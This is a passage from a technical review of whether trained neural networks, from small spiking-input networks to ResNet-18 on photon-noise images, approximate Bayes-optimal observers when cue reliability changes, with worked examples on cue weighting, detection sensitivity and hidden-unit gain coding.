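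Categorisation comes closest to the kind of test that Lippl and colleagues recommend. The network was trained only at the highest reliability, where it can learn how the class depends on the orientation. At lower gains, the correct output is that relation averaged over all the orientations that remain possible given the spikes. Failure would also show clearly in the information loss. In the earlier example, an observer who kept the low-noise boundary at a noise variance of 25 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy. If that observer also computed probabilities as though the noise were still low, the information loss would be about 200%, because the observer would be overconfident about measurements well away from the centre. A good score in this task is probably the best evidence in the set that a network can handle new reliabilities, though it comes from a single training gain.

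### The cue-conflict experiment

Orhan and Ma examined more closely how the network handles unequal gains in cue combination, using higher gains, where edge effects hardly matter.

The first test used a network trained on just 50 examples. In every example, both cues came from the same stimulus, and the gains were either (5, 5) or (25, 25). If the network had the usual 200 hidden units, it had about 20,400 adjustable weights and biases, or roughly 400 per example. The test covered all 25 pairs of gains from 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

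To measure how much weight the network gave to each cue, Orhan and Ma had to make the cues disagree, because every weighting gives the same answer when they agree. On conflict trials, they drew the first stimulus $s_1$ at random from an interval and set the second to $s_1+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ was between half and twice the interval's length, in either direction. In their earlier draft, the interval ran from −4 to 4, so the conflicts ranged from 4 to 16. Psychologists use the same method with people, usually with small conflicts.

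The network's output $\hat s$ then gives the weight $w$ on the first cue:

$$\hat s=w\,\hat s_1+(1-w)\,\hat s_2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{\hat s-\hat s_2}{\hat s_1-\hat s_2},$$

where $\hat s_1$ and $\hat s_2$ are the optimal estimates from each cue alone. If these are 0 and 8 and the network answers 2, the weight on the first cue is 0.75. At these gains the optimal weight is close to $g_1/(g_1+g_2)$, so 0.75 would be right if the first gain were three times the second. Over the whole test, the ratio of the gains runs from 1/5 to 5 and the optimal weight from about 0.17 to 0.83.

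The network's weights followed the optimal ones closely across this 25-fold range of ratios. This is evidence that the network adjusted to reliability, because equal weighting would have produced 0.5 at every ratio. Its fractional RMSE of 10.9% alone is not such evidence, since the equal-reliability model's error for the same ratios of gains, calculated earlier, was slightly lower, at 9%. Presumably most of the network's excess error came from imprecise reading of the stimulus after so few examples.

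The network can't have learned these weights from Poisson variation as easily as it might at low gain. At a gain of 5, a population like the one above fires about 48 spikes, and the two counts on a training trial are within a factor of 1.5 of each other about 95% of the time. The conflicts were also new to the network, because with $\sigma_f^2=10$ the two single-cue estimates would typically differ by about 0.6 in training at this gain, while the smallest conflict in the draft was 4.

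### How much of the generalisation comes from the task

Orhan and Ma give two reasons for the networks' success at new gains. One is that some of the changes leave the optimal answer wholly or partly unaffected. Cue combination, for example, is gain-invariant. A network that is correct at (5, 5) and (25, 25) will also be correct at (10, 10), (15, 15) and (20, 20) if its answers stay steady in between. These three pairs are therefore a weak test of how the network handles reliability, and the informative pairs are the other 20 new ones, which all have unequal gains.

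Even at unequal gains, a network could weight the cues correctly without representing how reliable either one is. The optimal estimate averages over all the spikes from both cues, so it depends only on the summed spike counts of corresponding neurons in the two populations. If the cues agree, these sums have the same distribution at gains of 5 and 25 as at 15 and 15. A network that learned to pool the two populations and average the pooled spikes would therefore give each cue the right weight at every pair of gains, and we can't tell from the cue weights whether the trained network does anything more. The hand-designed scheme of Ma and colleagues combines cues by the same pooling, which gives the Bayesian answer in this task.

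In comments published by Nature Communications, a reviewer asked for the comparison to include a condition in which one gain was zero. Orhan and Ma declined, arguing that this is no longer cue combination. Such a condition would also be a poor test for an explicit representation of reliability, because the silent cue would automatically have no effect on a network that pooled spikes.

The other reason Orhan and Ma give is inductive bias, meaning how a network tends to behave where it has no data. In a small demonstration in their earlier draft, two networks learned to give the same output for two widely separated clusters of points. Both fitted the training points equally well, but outside the training data the network with rectified linear units was nearly constant, while the one with cosine units produced a more complicated function. A tendency towards flat functions suits a gain-invariant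 task, because the correct output does not change with gain.

Invariance helps less in the gain-dependent tasks, but these tasks have other structure that could help a network generalize. In causal inference, the approximate rule depends on reliability only through the sum of the two noise variances, which are proportional to $1/g_1$ and $1/g_2$. For every test pair, $1/g_1+1/g_2$ lies between the values for the two training pairs, 0.8 and 4. For example, gains of 0.5 and 2.5 give 2.4, the same as two equal gains of 0.83. In visual search, each item's evidence depends only on the spikes at its own location, so a network that had learned to evaluate each location separately at both gains could handle any mixture of them. But it would have to learn to do this from displays in which all four items were equally reliable.

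### Inside and outside the trained range

*Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), a conference abstract, objects that Orhan and Ma tested gains between the trained ones (interpolation) but not beyond them (extrapolation). The objection is fair for most of the tasks, but not for categorisation, where all six test gains were below the training gain. The unequal pairs in cue combination are hard to classify because each gain is within its trained range, but the ratio between them is far outside the ratios in training.

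Kalburge and Lengyel tested both cases. For interpolation, they trained networks on gains of 0.25 and 1.25 and tested them on the values in between. For extrapolation, they trained networks only on gains of 0.25 and 0.5 and tested them on the remaining gains, up to 1.25. The extrapolation is a large step because, with the population used above, 12 or more spikes occur on about 55% of trials at a gain of 1.25 but on only about 0.4% at a gain of 0.5.

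The networks' estimates stayed close to the Bayes-optimal ones under interpolation in cue combination, coordinate transformation and Kalman filtering. They became slightly worse under extrapolation in all three tasks but remained qualitatively similar to the optimal estimates.

The conference abstract reaches a more negative conclusion with the same choice of gains, stating that the networks "do not generalize out-of-sample". It used a different criterion, which was how well a probe could recover the whole posterior from the hidden units. After extrapolation training, the recovered posterior was not consistently better than one with the right mean and a fixed width. The two findings are compatible because a network can fail this test and still give good estimates.

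However, the mild loss of accuracy is not strong evidence that the networks adjusted to the new reliabilities. If both cues take gains from 0.75, 1 and 1.25, one gain is never more than 1.7 times the other, and weighting the cues equally would give a fractional RMSE of only about 5%, ignoring edge effects. The result mainly shows that the networks could still estimate the position of the stimulus from more spikes than they received in training.

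Their filtering task varies the noise variance instead of the gain, so it extrapolates in the opposite direction. The network is trained at 0.25 and 0.5, the two most reliable conditions, and tested at noisier ones. A filter that always gave new measurements a weight of 0.63, the best fixed value for the training conditions, would have an RMSE about 9% higher than a filter given the noise level. Here too, a network's performance could degrade only mildly even if it did not track reliability at all.

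A more demanding test would combine the two designs by training the network on a narrow range of matched gains, then testing it on strongly unequal pairs outside that range and measuring cue weights as well as error.

### When contrast changes more than the gain

All of these tests assume that reliability only scales the responses. This assumption is false for two other inputs described earlier. In the motion direction task, coherence also changes the baseline, and in the speed task, contrast also shifts each cell's preferred speed. Trained networks were near-optimal on both.

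The hand-designed scheme of adding spikes fails on both. It works when a spike from a given neuron gives the same evidence about the stimulus at every contrast. For independent Poisson neurons, a spike from neuron $i$ adds $\log f_i(s,c)$ to the log-likelihood of stimulus $s$ at contrast $c$. If $f_i(s,c)=g(c)f_i(s)$, this becomes $\log g(c)+\log f_i(s)$, and only the second term depends on the stimulus. The scheme can then add spikes from low-contrast and high-contrast cues together.

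With coherence the logarithm no longer splits. The spike's contribution is

$$\log\big[c\,f_i(s)+(1-c)\,\beta\big],$$

in which $c$ and $s$ are tangled together. Take the Gaussian tuning curves of the earlier examples, with a baseline of 0.194 to keep the average response constant. At full coherence, a spike from a neuron whose preferred direction is four tuning widths from $s$ lowers the log-likelihood of $s$ by 8, compared with a spike from a neuron that prefers $s$ exactly. At a coherence of 0.25 the difference is only 1.0, since the stray spike is probably just background. Adding the spikes of a coherent cue to those of an incoherent one treats both kinds of evidence as equal.

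Speed causes a different problem because a neuron's preferred speed depends on contrast. In Orhan and Ma's tuning formula, the preferred speed is $10\,g(c)\,\phi$, where $\phi$ is the neuron's label and $g(c)$ falls from 0.33 at full contrast to 0.14 at a contrast of 0.05. If two cues come from the same speed of 3.3, the most active neuron has a label of 1.0 in a full-contrast population and 2.3 in a population at a contrast of 0.05. Adding the populations neuron by neuron therefore produces two separate peaks of activity for one speed. The peak response also falls with contrast, from about 2.2 spikes to 1.2, over a constant baseline of 0.5.

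The networks were trained on such inputs, so their success does not demonstrate transfer. Lippl and colleagues argue that a genuine representation of uncertainty should be largely the same whatever the source of the uncertainty, a property they call source invariance. One could check for this by training a network on cues that vary in gain and then testing it on cues that vary in coherence. A network that had learned to judge reliability by counting spikes would fail, because a low-coherence population fires as many spikes as a high-coherence one. That failure would count only weakly against the network, since even a Bayesian observer would need to know how coherence affects the neurons before it could interpret their responses.

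The networks were also tested on a narrow range of codes. Orhan and Ma's earlier draft said their networks could approximate optimal estimates regardless of how the inputs encode reliability. The reviewer in the *Nature Communications* file called this too strong because Orhan and Ma had not tried qualitatively different schemes. In one such scheme, some neurons represent the mean of the stimulus and others its variance. In another, called neural sampling, a population's activity fluctuates over time between values the stimulus might have, and a wider fluctuation means greater uncertainty. A network that receives a single set of spike counts per trial would have no fluctuation to measure. In their reply, Orhan and Ma agreed that they had tested only three ways of encoding reliability and could not rule out failure with others. In the published paper, they claim only "evidence for the robustness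 of our approach" to variations in the code.

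## Convolutional networks and photon noise in images

The spike counts in the earlier tasks came from idealised neurons that already responded selectively to the quantity of interest. In a photograph, the randomness arises at the camera sensor, where the number of photons each pixel captures during an exposure follows a Poisson distribution. A network that receives such an image has to learn which pattern of pixels matters before it can use the photon counts as evidence.

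### The optimal test on photon counts

The simplest image task is to detect a known signal, such as a faint grating, on a known background. Let $\alpha_i$ be the mean number of photons at pixel $i$ without the signal and $\beta_i$ the mean number with it. If the pixels vary independently and pixel $i$ captures $N_i$ photons, the log-likelihood ratio for "present" against "absent" is

$$\ell=\sum_i N_i\log\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha_i}-\sum_i(\beta_i-\alpha_i).$$

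When half the images contain the signal, the best answer is "present" whenever $\ell$ is positive. This likelihood-ratio test compares a weighted sum of photon counts with a threshold. The weights, one per pixel, form a template.

Suppose two pixels each have a background of 100 photons, and the signal raises the first to 110 and lowers the second to 90. If the sensor captures 112 and 95 photons, then $\ell = 112\log 1.1+95\log 0.9=0.67$, and the probability that the signal is present is 0.66.

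Vision scientists measure detection with d-prime, written $d'$, which is the distance between an observer's internal responses to "present" and "absent" images, in standard deviations. They calculate it from the rate of hits (correct "present" answers) and the rate of false alarms:

$$d'=Z(\text{hit rate})-Z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $Z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An observer with 77% hits and 23% false alarms has a $d'$ of 1.5. For the optimal observer, $d'$ also follows directly from the mean photon counts:

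$$d'=\frac{\sum_i(\beta_i-\alpha_i)\log(\beta_i/\alpha_i)}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i(\alpha_i+\beta_i)\log^2(\beta_i/\alpha_i)}}.$$

This gives 1.42 for the two pixels, so even the optimal observer would be right only about 76% of the time.

For a faint pattern with values $s_i$ and contrast $c$ on a uniform background of $\alpha$ photons per pixel, the formula reduces to $d'\approx c\sqrt{\alpha\sum_i s_i^2}$. Doubling $d'$ takes either twice the contrast or four times the light. The light level acts like gain here because it multiplies all the counts, while contrast sets how far the signal departs from the background. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the contrast at which $d'$ reaches a chosen value, 1.5 in the experiments below.

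### Gratings, faces and textures

Reith and Wandell (2020), in *A Convolutional Neural Network Reaches Optimal Sensitivity for Detecting Some, but Not All, Patterns*, compared trained networks with this optimal observer. They simulated a camera whose only noise was photon noise, with about 300 photons per pixel and, for most patterns, 238 × 238 pixels. By the formula above, the optimal observer's $d'$ for a broad grating reaches 1.5 at a contrast of about 0.0005. At that contrast, the brightest parts of the grating receive about 0.15 extra photons per pixel, while each pixel's count has a standard deviation of about 17. The grating is detectable only because the observer combines evidence from nearly 57,000 pixels.

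Their main network was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers and about 11 million weights. It is a convolutional network, so each layer slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. They trained it from random initial weights, using cross-entropy, on 300,000 images, each with fresh noise. For comparison, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns one weight per pixel, on 10,000 images.

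| Pattern | ResNet-18: sensitivity below optimum | Linear SVM: sensitivity below optimum | Light an optimal observer would need to match ResNet-18 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gratings | 2.9% | 63% | 94% |
| Faces | 5.9% | about 67% | 89% |
| Repetitive textures | 18% | 64% | 67% |
| Irregular textures | about 67% | about 67% | 11% |
| Grating with its pixels scrambled | 70% | about 62% | 9% |

The last column is the square of the network's relative sensitivity. This makes the differences easier to judge because the square is the fraction of photons the network effectively uses. A network with a third of the optimal sensitivity effectively uses one photon in nine.

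The textures came from cellular automata, which build a pattern row by row, using a fixed rule to set each cell from the cells directly above it. Under some rules the pattern starts to repeat, and under others it stays irregular. The 18% gap for repetitive textures is an average, and the gap for individual rules was as large as 29%. For irregular textures, Reith and Wandell give the gap as threefold in their results and 2.5-fold in their discussion. ResNet-18 was also close to optimal for plain disks of all sizes.

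The SVM did about equally badly on every pattern. Since the optimal rule is linear, the SVM's deficit must come from how it was fitted. A cruder linear learner subtracts the average "absent" image from the average "present" image and uses the difference as its template. With 10,000 training images, its sensitivity would be about half the optimum for any pattern, and with 300,000 it would be only 11% to 12% below the optimum. ResNet-18 does better than the cruder learner with 300,000 images would on gratings and faces, but far worse on irregular textures. Its tie with the SVM on those textures overstates how well it did, because the cruder learner should have easily beaten both with the same 300,000 images.

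Two older convolutional networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, did worse than ResNet-18 on most patterns. Their sensitivity to faces was about half the optimum, and they detected even the repetitive textures poorly. Reith and Wandell had to lower the initial learning rate a hundredfold to get these networks to train, and they note that other settings might have improved the results.

### What separate training at each contrast leaves out

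Reith and Wandell trained a new network for every pattern at every contrast. Each network therefore needed only one template and one threshold, and we can't tell from its score how it would perform at a contrast it had not seen. This is a narrower test than full-gain training, in which a single network had to handle every gain.

Even if they had tested new contrasts, $d'$ might not have revealed a failure, because it doesn't depend on where the network sets its threshold. For a faint signal, the shape of the best template hardly depends on contrast, but the best threshold changes with contrast because it lies halfway between the average responses to "present" and "absent" images. Suppose a network learned the optimal rule at a contrast where $d'$ is 3. At half that contrast, the average response to "present" images would equal its threshold, so it would detect only 50% of signals, with 7%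 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 72%, compared with 77% for the optimal observer, although both would have a $d'$ of 1.5.

A stricter test is to compare the network's output with the true posterior on each image. Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2019) did this for a known signal on a known background in *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks*. They added convolutional layers to a network until its validation loss stopped falling, at three layers. The mean squared difference between its output and the true posterior was 0.003, so the two typically differed by about 0.05. Its efficiency, the squared ratio of its $d'$ to the optimal $d'$, was 99%.

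The best linear observer did worse in that task, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.831, compared with 0.890 for the network. AUC is the probability that an observer gives a higher score to a random "present" image than to a random "absent" one. A linear rule would have been enough for the plain photon noise of Reith and Wandell's camera, so the noise in this task was almost certainly different. The result is good evidence that a small convolutional network can learn a nonlinear optimal rule, at least for the one signal it was trained on.

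### Why irregular textures are hard

The optimal observer performs as well on irregular textures as on regular ones. Shuffling the pixels of a grating does not reduce its sensitivity, because it uses a template shuffled in the same way. ResNet-18 lost 70% of its sensitivity when the pixels were shuffled.

Reith and Wandell suggest that the cause is the small number of weights in the network's first layer. The optimal rule for a 256 × 256 image uses 131,072 numbers, one per pixel for each of the two classes. The first layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, which gives 3,136 weights, about 2% as many.

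The cause is probably that the network applies the same filters everywhere. A grating repeats, so each training image contains many noisy examples of the same local pattern, and shared filters can learn from all of them at once. That would also explain why ResNet-18 did better on gratings than a learner that treats every pixel separately. The number of filters alone can't be the explanation, because a 7 × 7 patch contains 49 numbers, so 64 filters are enough to describe any patch completely, and the later layers have millions of weights.

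In an irregular texture, a filter that suits one patch picks up mostly noise elsewhere. ResNet-18 also averages its last layer of features over the whole image, which dilutes evidence that is useful in only one place. Approximation theory guarantees that a large enough network could still represent the right template, but this one did not learn it from 300,000 examples.

### Invertible transforms that hurt a network

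Shuffling pixels is one example of an invertible linear transform, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the original pixels in such a way that the original image can be recovered exactly. No such transform affects the optimal observer. If $\mathbf y=\mathbf A\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf A$ is invertible, then

$$\frac{p(\mathbf y\mid\text{present})}{p(\mathbf y\mid\text{absent})}=\frac{p(\mathbf x\mid\text{present})/|\det\mathbf A|}{p(\mathbf x\mid\text{absent})/|\det\mathbf A|}=\frac{p(\mathbf x\mid\text{present})}{p(\mathbf x\mid\text{absent})}.$$

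Omer, Caucci and Kupinski (2020), in *Limitations of CNNs for Approximating the Ideal Observer*, trained convolutional networks to detect a texture and found that some transforms of this kind lowered performance below the optimum. Adding training images and layers did not close the gap. A further linear transform, which changed the correlations between pixels, then improved the AUC. Neither transform changed the information in the image, so the difference must come from how well the arrangement of the pixels suited the network.

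Compressing images can help a trained network, even though compression discards information and so can never help an optimal observer. *A signal detection model for quantifying over-regularization* (2020) similarly notes that, from the ideal observer's perspective, there is no reason to reconstruct a medical image at all. In *CNN performance dependence on linear image processing* (2020), Omer and colleagues found that when training images were scarce, compressing the images first could raise a network's AUC from 0.56, barely above chance, to 0.93. With fewer inputs the network had less to learn, which more than made up for the lost information.

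*Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) reports a similar pattern for image restoration. Convolutional networks with fewer than four modules detected signals better in restored images, but larger networks did better with the original degraded images. The larger networks presumably didn't need restoration to make information easier to extract, and they could also use information that restoration had removed.

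These results matter outside the laboratory because some instruments record transformed images. A magnetic resonance scanner, for example, measures the Fourier transform of an image, which is another invertible linear transform. Reith and Wandell list such data among the signals that resemble their irregular textures. A network's distance from the optimum on one set of images is therefore a poor guide to its distance on another, even when both contain the same information.

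### A target in one of several places

In their experiment closest to visual search, Reith and Wandell used a small striped patch that could appear in any of up to 16 places. ResNet-18 again matched their benchmark, and both were about half as sensitive with 16 possible places as with one, while the SVM's sensitivity fell to about a quarter.

The SVM's drop is expected from a linear rule. It has to give all 16 places the same weight, so it adds up the noise from all of them although only one can contain the target. This multiplies the standard deviation of the sum by $\sqrt{16}=4$ and divides $d'$ by four. A better observer evaluates each place separately and gives most weight to the strongest evidence, which requires a nonlinear computation. ResNet-18's match is therefore more impressive here than for a grating in a known position, where one fixed template is optimal.

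The benchmark is slightly suboptimal for a yes-or-no question. It picks the most probable hypothesis, either "no target" or a target at one place, whereas the optimal rule averages the likelihood ratios over all the places, as in the earlier search task. Suppose there are four places with likelihood ratios of 3, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, and half the images contain a target. The average is 1.75, which is above 1, so the best answer is "present". But the benchmark answers "absent", because a target at any one place would need a likelihood ratio above 4 to be more probable than no target.

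The two rules usually agree. With 16 places, the benchmark rule needs 1.75 to 2 times the contrast it needs with one place, depending on the prior probability it gives to "no target". This is consistent with the loss of about half that Reith and Wandell measured.

Reith and Wandell call the experiment an initial analysis. It used one kind of target, no distractors, and equal reliability at every location, so it did not test whether the network could weight locations by reliability, as the earlier search task required.

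### Search and cueing in images

Sudhanshu Srivastava, Miguel Eckstein and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared convolutional networks with Bayes-optimal observers in tasks that psychologists use to study attention. In one of these, the cueing task, a tilted line may appear on the left or right of a noisy image, and a box marks one side. When the line appears, it is inside the box 80% of the time.

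The optimal observer computes a likelihood ratio for each side and averages them with weights of 0.8 for the boxed side and 0.2 for the other. If the ratio is 3 on the boxed side and 0.5 on the other, the average is 2.5 and the probability of a target is 0.71, assuming that half the images contain one. If the ratios are swapped, the average is 1.0 and the probability is 0.5. The observer therefore detects more targets inside the box, although it processes both sides equally well.

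Trained networks show the same advantage for the boxed side without any built-in attention mechanism. UC Santa Barbara, in a news report on the work, describes their performance as comparable to the optimal observer's. Srivastava's thesis, *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, extends the comparison to visual search and to contextual cueing, in which the surrounding scene predicts the target's location. The networks learned to use the predictive information in all three tasks. But they fitted human data better than the optimal observer did, so the two can't have given identical answers.

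Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2025), in *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, examined 1.8 million units in these networks. Chapman and Denison (2025) explain in *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network* that the units came from ten separately trained networks, each with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. Early layers responded to the target and the box separately, and later layers combined them. The optimal observer has the same stages, but the transitions between them were more gradual in the networks.

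Some units combined evidence from the two sides with weights that depended on the cue, much as the optimal rule does. The networks also relied on three mechanisms that the optimal observer lacks. In one, a boxed target on one side excited a unit and a boxed target on the other side inhibited it. In the optimal rule, stronger evidence for a target on either side always makes "present" more probable, so later layers would have to compensate for the inhibition to keep the output close to optimal. A network can therefore detect targets near-optimally with a computation that differs in its details from the Bayesian rule.

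Chapman and Denison attribute the cueing effect to learned associations between target and box features. Units tuned to a target inside a box contribute nothing when the target appears outside it, so performance drops. They argue that this mechanism is less flexible than human attention, which can follow a new instruction without training. If the box became uninformative, a Bayes-optimal observer would only have to change the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, but a network that had stored the association in its filters would probably need retraining.

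*Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks to Traditional Models of Covert Attention* (Soni, Srivastava and Eckstein, 2024) tested six models on search, including an optimal observer working directly on pixels, a five-layer network trained fully on the task, and a VGG-16 pretrained on photographs. It measured the set-size effect, the fall in accuracy as the number of distractors grows. Even an optimal observer shows this effect, because each extra distractor is another chance for noise to produce something that looks like the target. Both networks had set-size effects similar to the optimal observer's and smaller than those of models with limited capacity.

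The networks differed from the optimal observer when the target was defined by a combination of tilt and brightness. Soni and colleagues first adjusted the stimuli so that all the models performed equally well when a single feature was enough to find the target. Accuracy on the combined task then fell least for the optimal observer, more for the five-layer network, and still more for VGG-16. The networks therefore lost some information when combining the features. Because of the initial adjustment, the comparison does not measure how far each network was from the optimum on the single-feature searches.

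Full training may matter for these results. In the earlier study *Capacity limitations of visual search in deep convolutional neural networks* (2017), Endel Põder tested a network pretrained on photographs and found set-size effects clearly different from those of humans. Põder had no doubt that such a network could do much better if its lower layers were also trained.

*Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network that Learns to Covertly Attend* describes the images in the cueing work only as noisy, so the comparison with photon noise needs some care. At 300 photons per pixel and low contrast, a Poisson count is close to Gaussian with a nearly constant variance, so results for Gaussian noise should mostly carry over, though they might not with only a few photons per pixel.

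### Newer architectures

A transformer might do better than a convolutional network on irregular textures, though this appears to be untested with photon noise. It divides an image into patches and labels each with its position, so it can learn to treat the same local pattern differently in different places. Reith and Wandell mention transformers as an alternative with fewer restrictions on the weights.

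Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein (2026), in *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing*, joined a convolutional network to a pretrained language encoder so that phrases such as "attend left" could replace the box as the cue. The network used the verbal cues, but they compared it with people rather than with a Bayes-optimal observer.

*Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching for Signal-Known-Exactly Detection Tasks* (2026) does compare its method with the optimum. The method uses a network trained to remove noise, the same kind of training that underlies image generators. If a signal $\mathbf s$ simply adds to the image, then the probability of an image $\mathbf x$ with the signal equals the probability of $\mathbf x-\mathbf s$ without it. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore

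$$\log p_0(\mathbf x-\mathbf s)-\log p_0(\mathbf x)=-\int_0^1\mathbf s^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla\log p_0(\mathbf x-t\,\mathbf s)\,dt,$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of images without the signal. The gradient $\nabla\log p_0$, called the score, points towards images that are more probable under $p_0$. A denoising network can supply it. Under squared error, the best denoised image is the posterior mean of the clean image, and for Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ the score is the denoised image minus the noisy one, divided by $\sigma^2$.

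The test images had a "lumpy" background of randomly placed blobs, so the optimal observer had to average over possible backgrounds as well as account for noise. In preliminary results, the method came close to the optimal observer and did much better than the best linear observer. It needed only signal-free images for training, and one trained network can be used for any known signal. Changing the contrast requires only rescaling $\mathbf s$, whereas ResNet-18 was trained separately for each contrast.

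This flexibility comes from the formula, which the researchers supplied and which applies Bayes' rule to what the network learned about images without the signal. The result is therefore not evidence that training on correct answers alone would produce the same ability. The formula also assumes that the signal leaves the noise unchanged. With photon noise this is only approximately true, because extra light increases the variance, but the difference would be tiny for signals as faint as Reith and Wandell's gratings.

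## How hidden units carry information about gain

In a gain-invariant task such as cue combination, multiplying both gains by five produces about five times as many spikes but leaves the best answer unchanged. The output unit can only take a weighted sum of the hidden responses and add a constant, so the hidden layer has to compensate for the change in gain.

Without biases, a network of rectified units would increase its output fivefold when its input increased fivefold. Biases allow the network to avoid this because they do not grow with the input.

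### The mean response of a hidden unit

Orhan and Ma asked which weights and biases would make the average hidden response least sensitive to gain. Their model ignores the identity of individual units and describes the whole layer by a few averages. For one input pattern at a gain of 1, the weighted sums vary from one hidden unit to the next, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The biases have mean $\mu_b$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$. Gain multiplies the weighted sum but not the bias, so if the net input $x$ is roughly Gaussian across units, then

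$$x\sim\mathcal N(m,q^2),\qquad m=g\mu+\mu_b,\qquad q^2=g^2\sigma^2+\sigma_b^2 .$$

A unit responds only when $x$ is positive, which has probability $\Phi(m/q)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all units, with the silent ones counted as zero, gives the mean response

$$\bar h=\int_0^\infty x\,p(x)\,dx=m\,\Phi(m/q)+q\,\varphi(m/q),$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The effect of gain is easiest to see in the derivative:

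$$\frac{d\bar h}{dg}=\mu\,\Phi(m/q)+\frac{g\sigma^2}{q}\,\varphi(m/q).$$

The last term is always positive because higher gain spreads out the net inputs, and rectification keeps the longer upper tail while cutting off the lower one. The other term has the sign of $\mu$, so the two can cancel only if $\mu$ is negative. Since spike counts are never negative, this requires the average input weight to be negative. Large biases also help the terms cancel, because a large $\sigma_b$ increases $q$ and a large positive $\mu_b$ reduces $\varphi(m/q)$, and both shrink the last term.

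Orhan and Ma searched numerically for the parameter values that minimised the total change in $\bar h$ over a range of gains. They held the average response at a fixed positive level to rule out a silent layer, which would be useless even though its response would not change with gain. The best solution had a negative $\mu$, a positive $\mu_b$ and a large $\sigma_b$.

### A worked example

This comparison uses two settings, each at gains of 0.25 and 1.25, with $\sigma=1$ as the unit of measurement. The first has a slightly negative mean input and large biases ($\mu=-0.2$, $\mu_b=2$, $\sigma_b=2$). The second has zero mean input, zero mean bias and a small bias spread ($\mu=0$, $\mu_b=0$, $\sigma_b=0.1$).

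| | Large biases, gain 0.25 | Large biases, gain 1.25 | Small biases, gain 0.25 | Small biases, gain 1.25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Units that respond | 83% | 77% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean response of those units | 2.55 | 2.68 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Mean response of all units | 2.13 | 2.06 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Kurtosis | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

With large biases, fewer units respond at the higher gain but each responds more strongly, so the overall mean falls by only 3%. With small biases, the same half of the units respond on average, and the mean grows almost fivefold.

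Orhan and Ma measured sparsity by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is high when a few units respond far more than the rest. Multiplying all the responses by a constant does not change it, so it stays at 5.4 in the layer with small biases. That layer is the sparser of the two at both gains, but its sparsity carries no information about gain.

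In this example, the mean response changes little mainly because the biases are large. If the mean input were zero instead of −0.2, with the same biases, the mean response would still rise only from 2.17 to 2.26.

The model multiplies a fixed input pattern by the gain, but real Poisson counts also have noise, which grows more slowly than the gain. With two populations like the one Quax and colleagues used, the spread of the weighted sums would grow about 2.8-fold between these gains instead of fivefold. This hardly affects the example, where the mean would go from 2.14 to 2.05.

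A more serious simplification is the assumption that a unit's response is independent of its output weight. The output of a layer of $n$ units is, apart from its constant, exactly

$$y=n\,\big[\,\bar w\,\bar h+\operatorname{cov}(w,h)\,\big],$$

and Orhan and Ma's argument keeps only the product of the means. But a network that estimates a stimulus must give different answers to −4 and 4, even if both produce the same mean activity, and the difference then has to come from the covariance. A steady mean removes one way for gain to affect the answer without guaranteeing that the answer is steady. The model is best treated as a source of predictions about trained networks.

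### What the trained networks did

A network trained on coordinate transformation matched the predictions well. Its input weights tended to be negative, and its mean bias was positive. Across trials, the sparsity of the hidden layer had a correlation of 0.81 with the mean input response, while mean hidden activity had a correlation of 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

The networks trained on cue combination, Kalman filtering and categorisation showed the same pattern, in which sparsity was strongly linked to the input and mean activity was weakly linked or not linked at all. Those trained on causal inference, stimulus demixing and visual search showed the reverse. In the causal inference network, the mean input and mean bias were both slightly below zero, much like in the small-bias example.

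Categorisation has a sigmoid output and uses cross-entropy, like the three tasks in the other group, but its hidden layer behaved like those of the estimation tasks. This suggests that the difference between the groups comes from how much the optimal output depends on gain rather than from the type of output.

The recurrent networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units showed a similar pattern of correlations. If the mechanism is also the same, their average input weight must be negative. Because these networks have four excitatory inputs for every inhibitory one, inhibitory weights would have to be, on average, more than four times as large as excitatory ones.

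The two codes are less cleanly separated in the networks of Quax and colleagues, where higher contrast reduced the number of active units but also raised average activity. In their estimation task, average activity also rose slightly at the lowest contrast. Orhan and Ma's formula can produce this shape. With the large biases of the example, the mean response is 2.12 at a gain of 0.3, falls to a minimum of 2.06 near a gain of 1.2, and climbs to 2.28 at a gain of 3.2. So the mean may stay steady only over a limited range of gains, and the estimation task covered a wider one, from 0.30 to 3.2.

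Quax and colleagues also found that the number of active units depended on the stimulus. In their classification task, contrast strongly affected this number only for stimuli near the boundary between the classes, and at high contrast more units responded when the class was clear. The number of active units would therefore be an ambiguous measure of contrast without some information about the stimulus.

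The 0.81 correlation is similarly ambiguous. The mean input response is the total spike count divided by the number of neurons, and it can stay the same while the precision of the answer changes. In coordinate transformation with $\sigma_f^2=10$, for example, counts of 8 and 2 give a posterior variance of 6.25, while counts of 5 and 5 give a variance of 4. A strong correlation with input strength is therefore good evidence that sparsity carries information about gain, but weaker evidence that sparsity tracks the uncertainty of the answer. Kalburge and Lengyel dispute that the hidden layers encode a posterior at all.

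### Sharper or taller tuning curves

The same contrast appears in how single hidden units respond to different stimuli. Raising the gain narrowed the units' tuning curves in the coordinate transformation network, but in the causal inference network it mostly made them taller without changing their shape.

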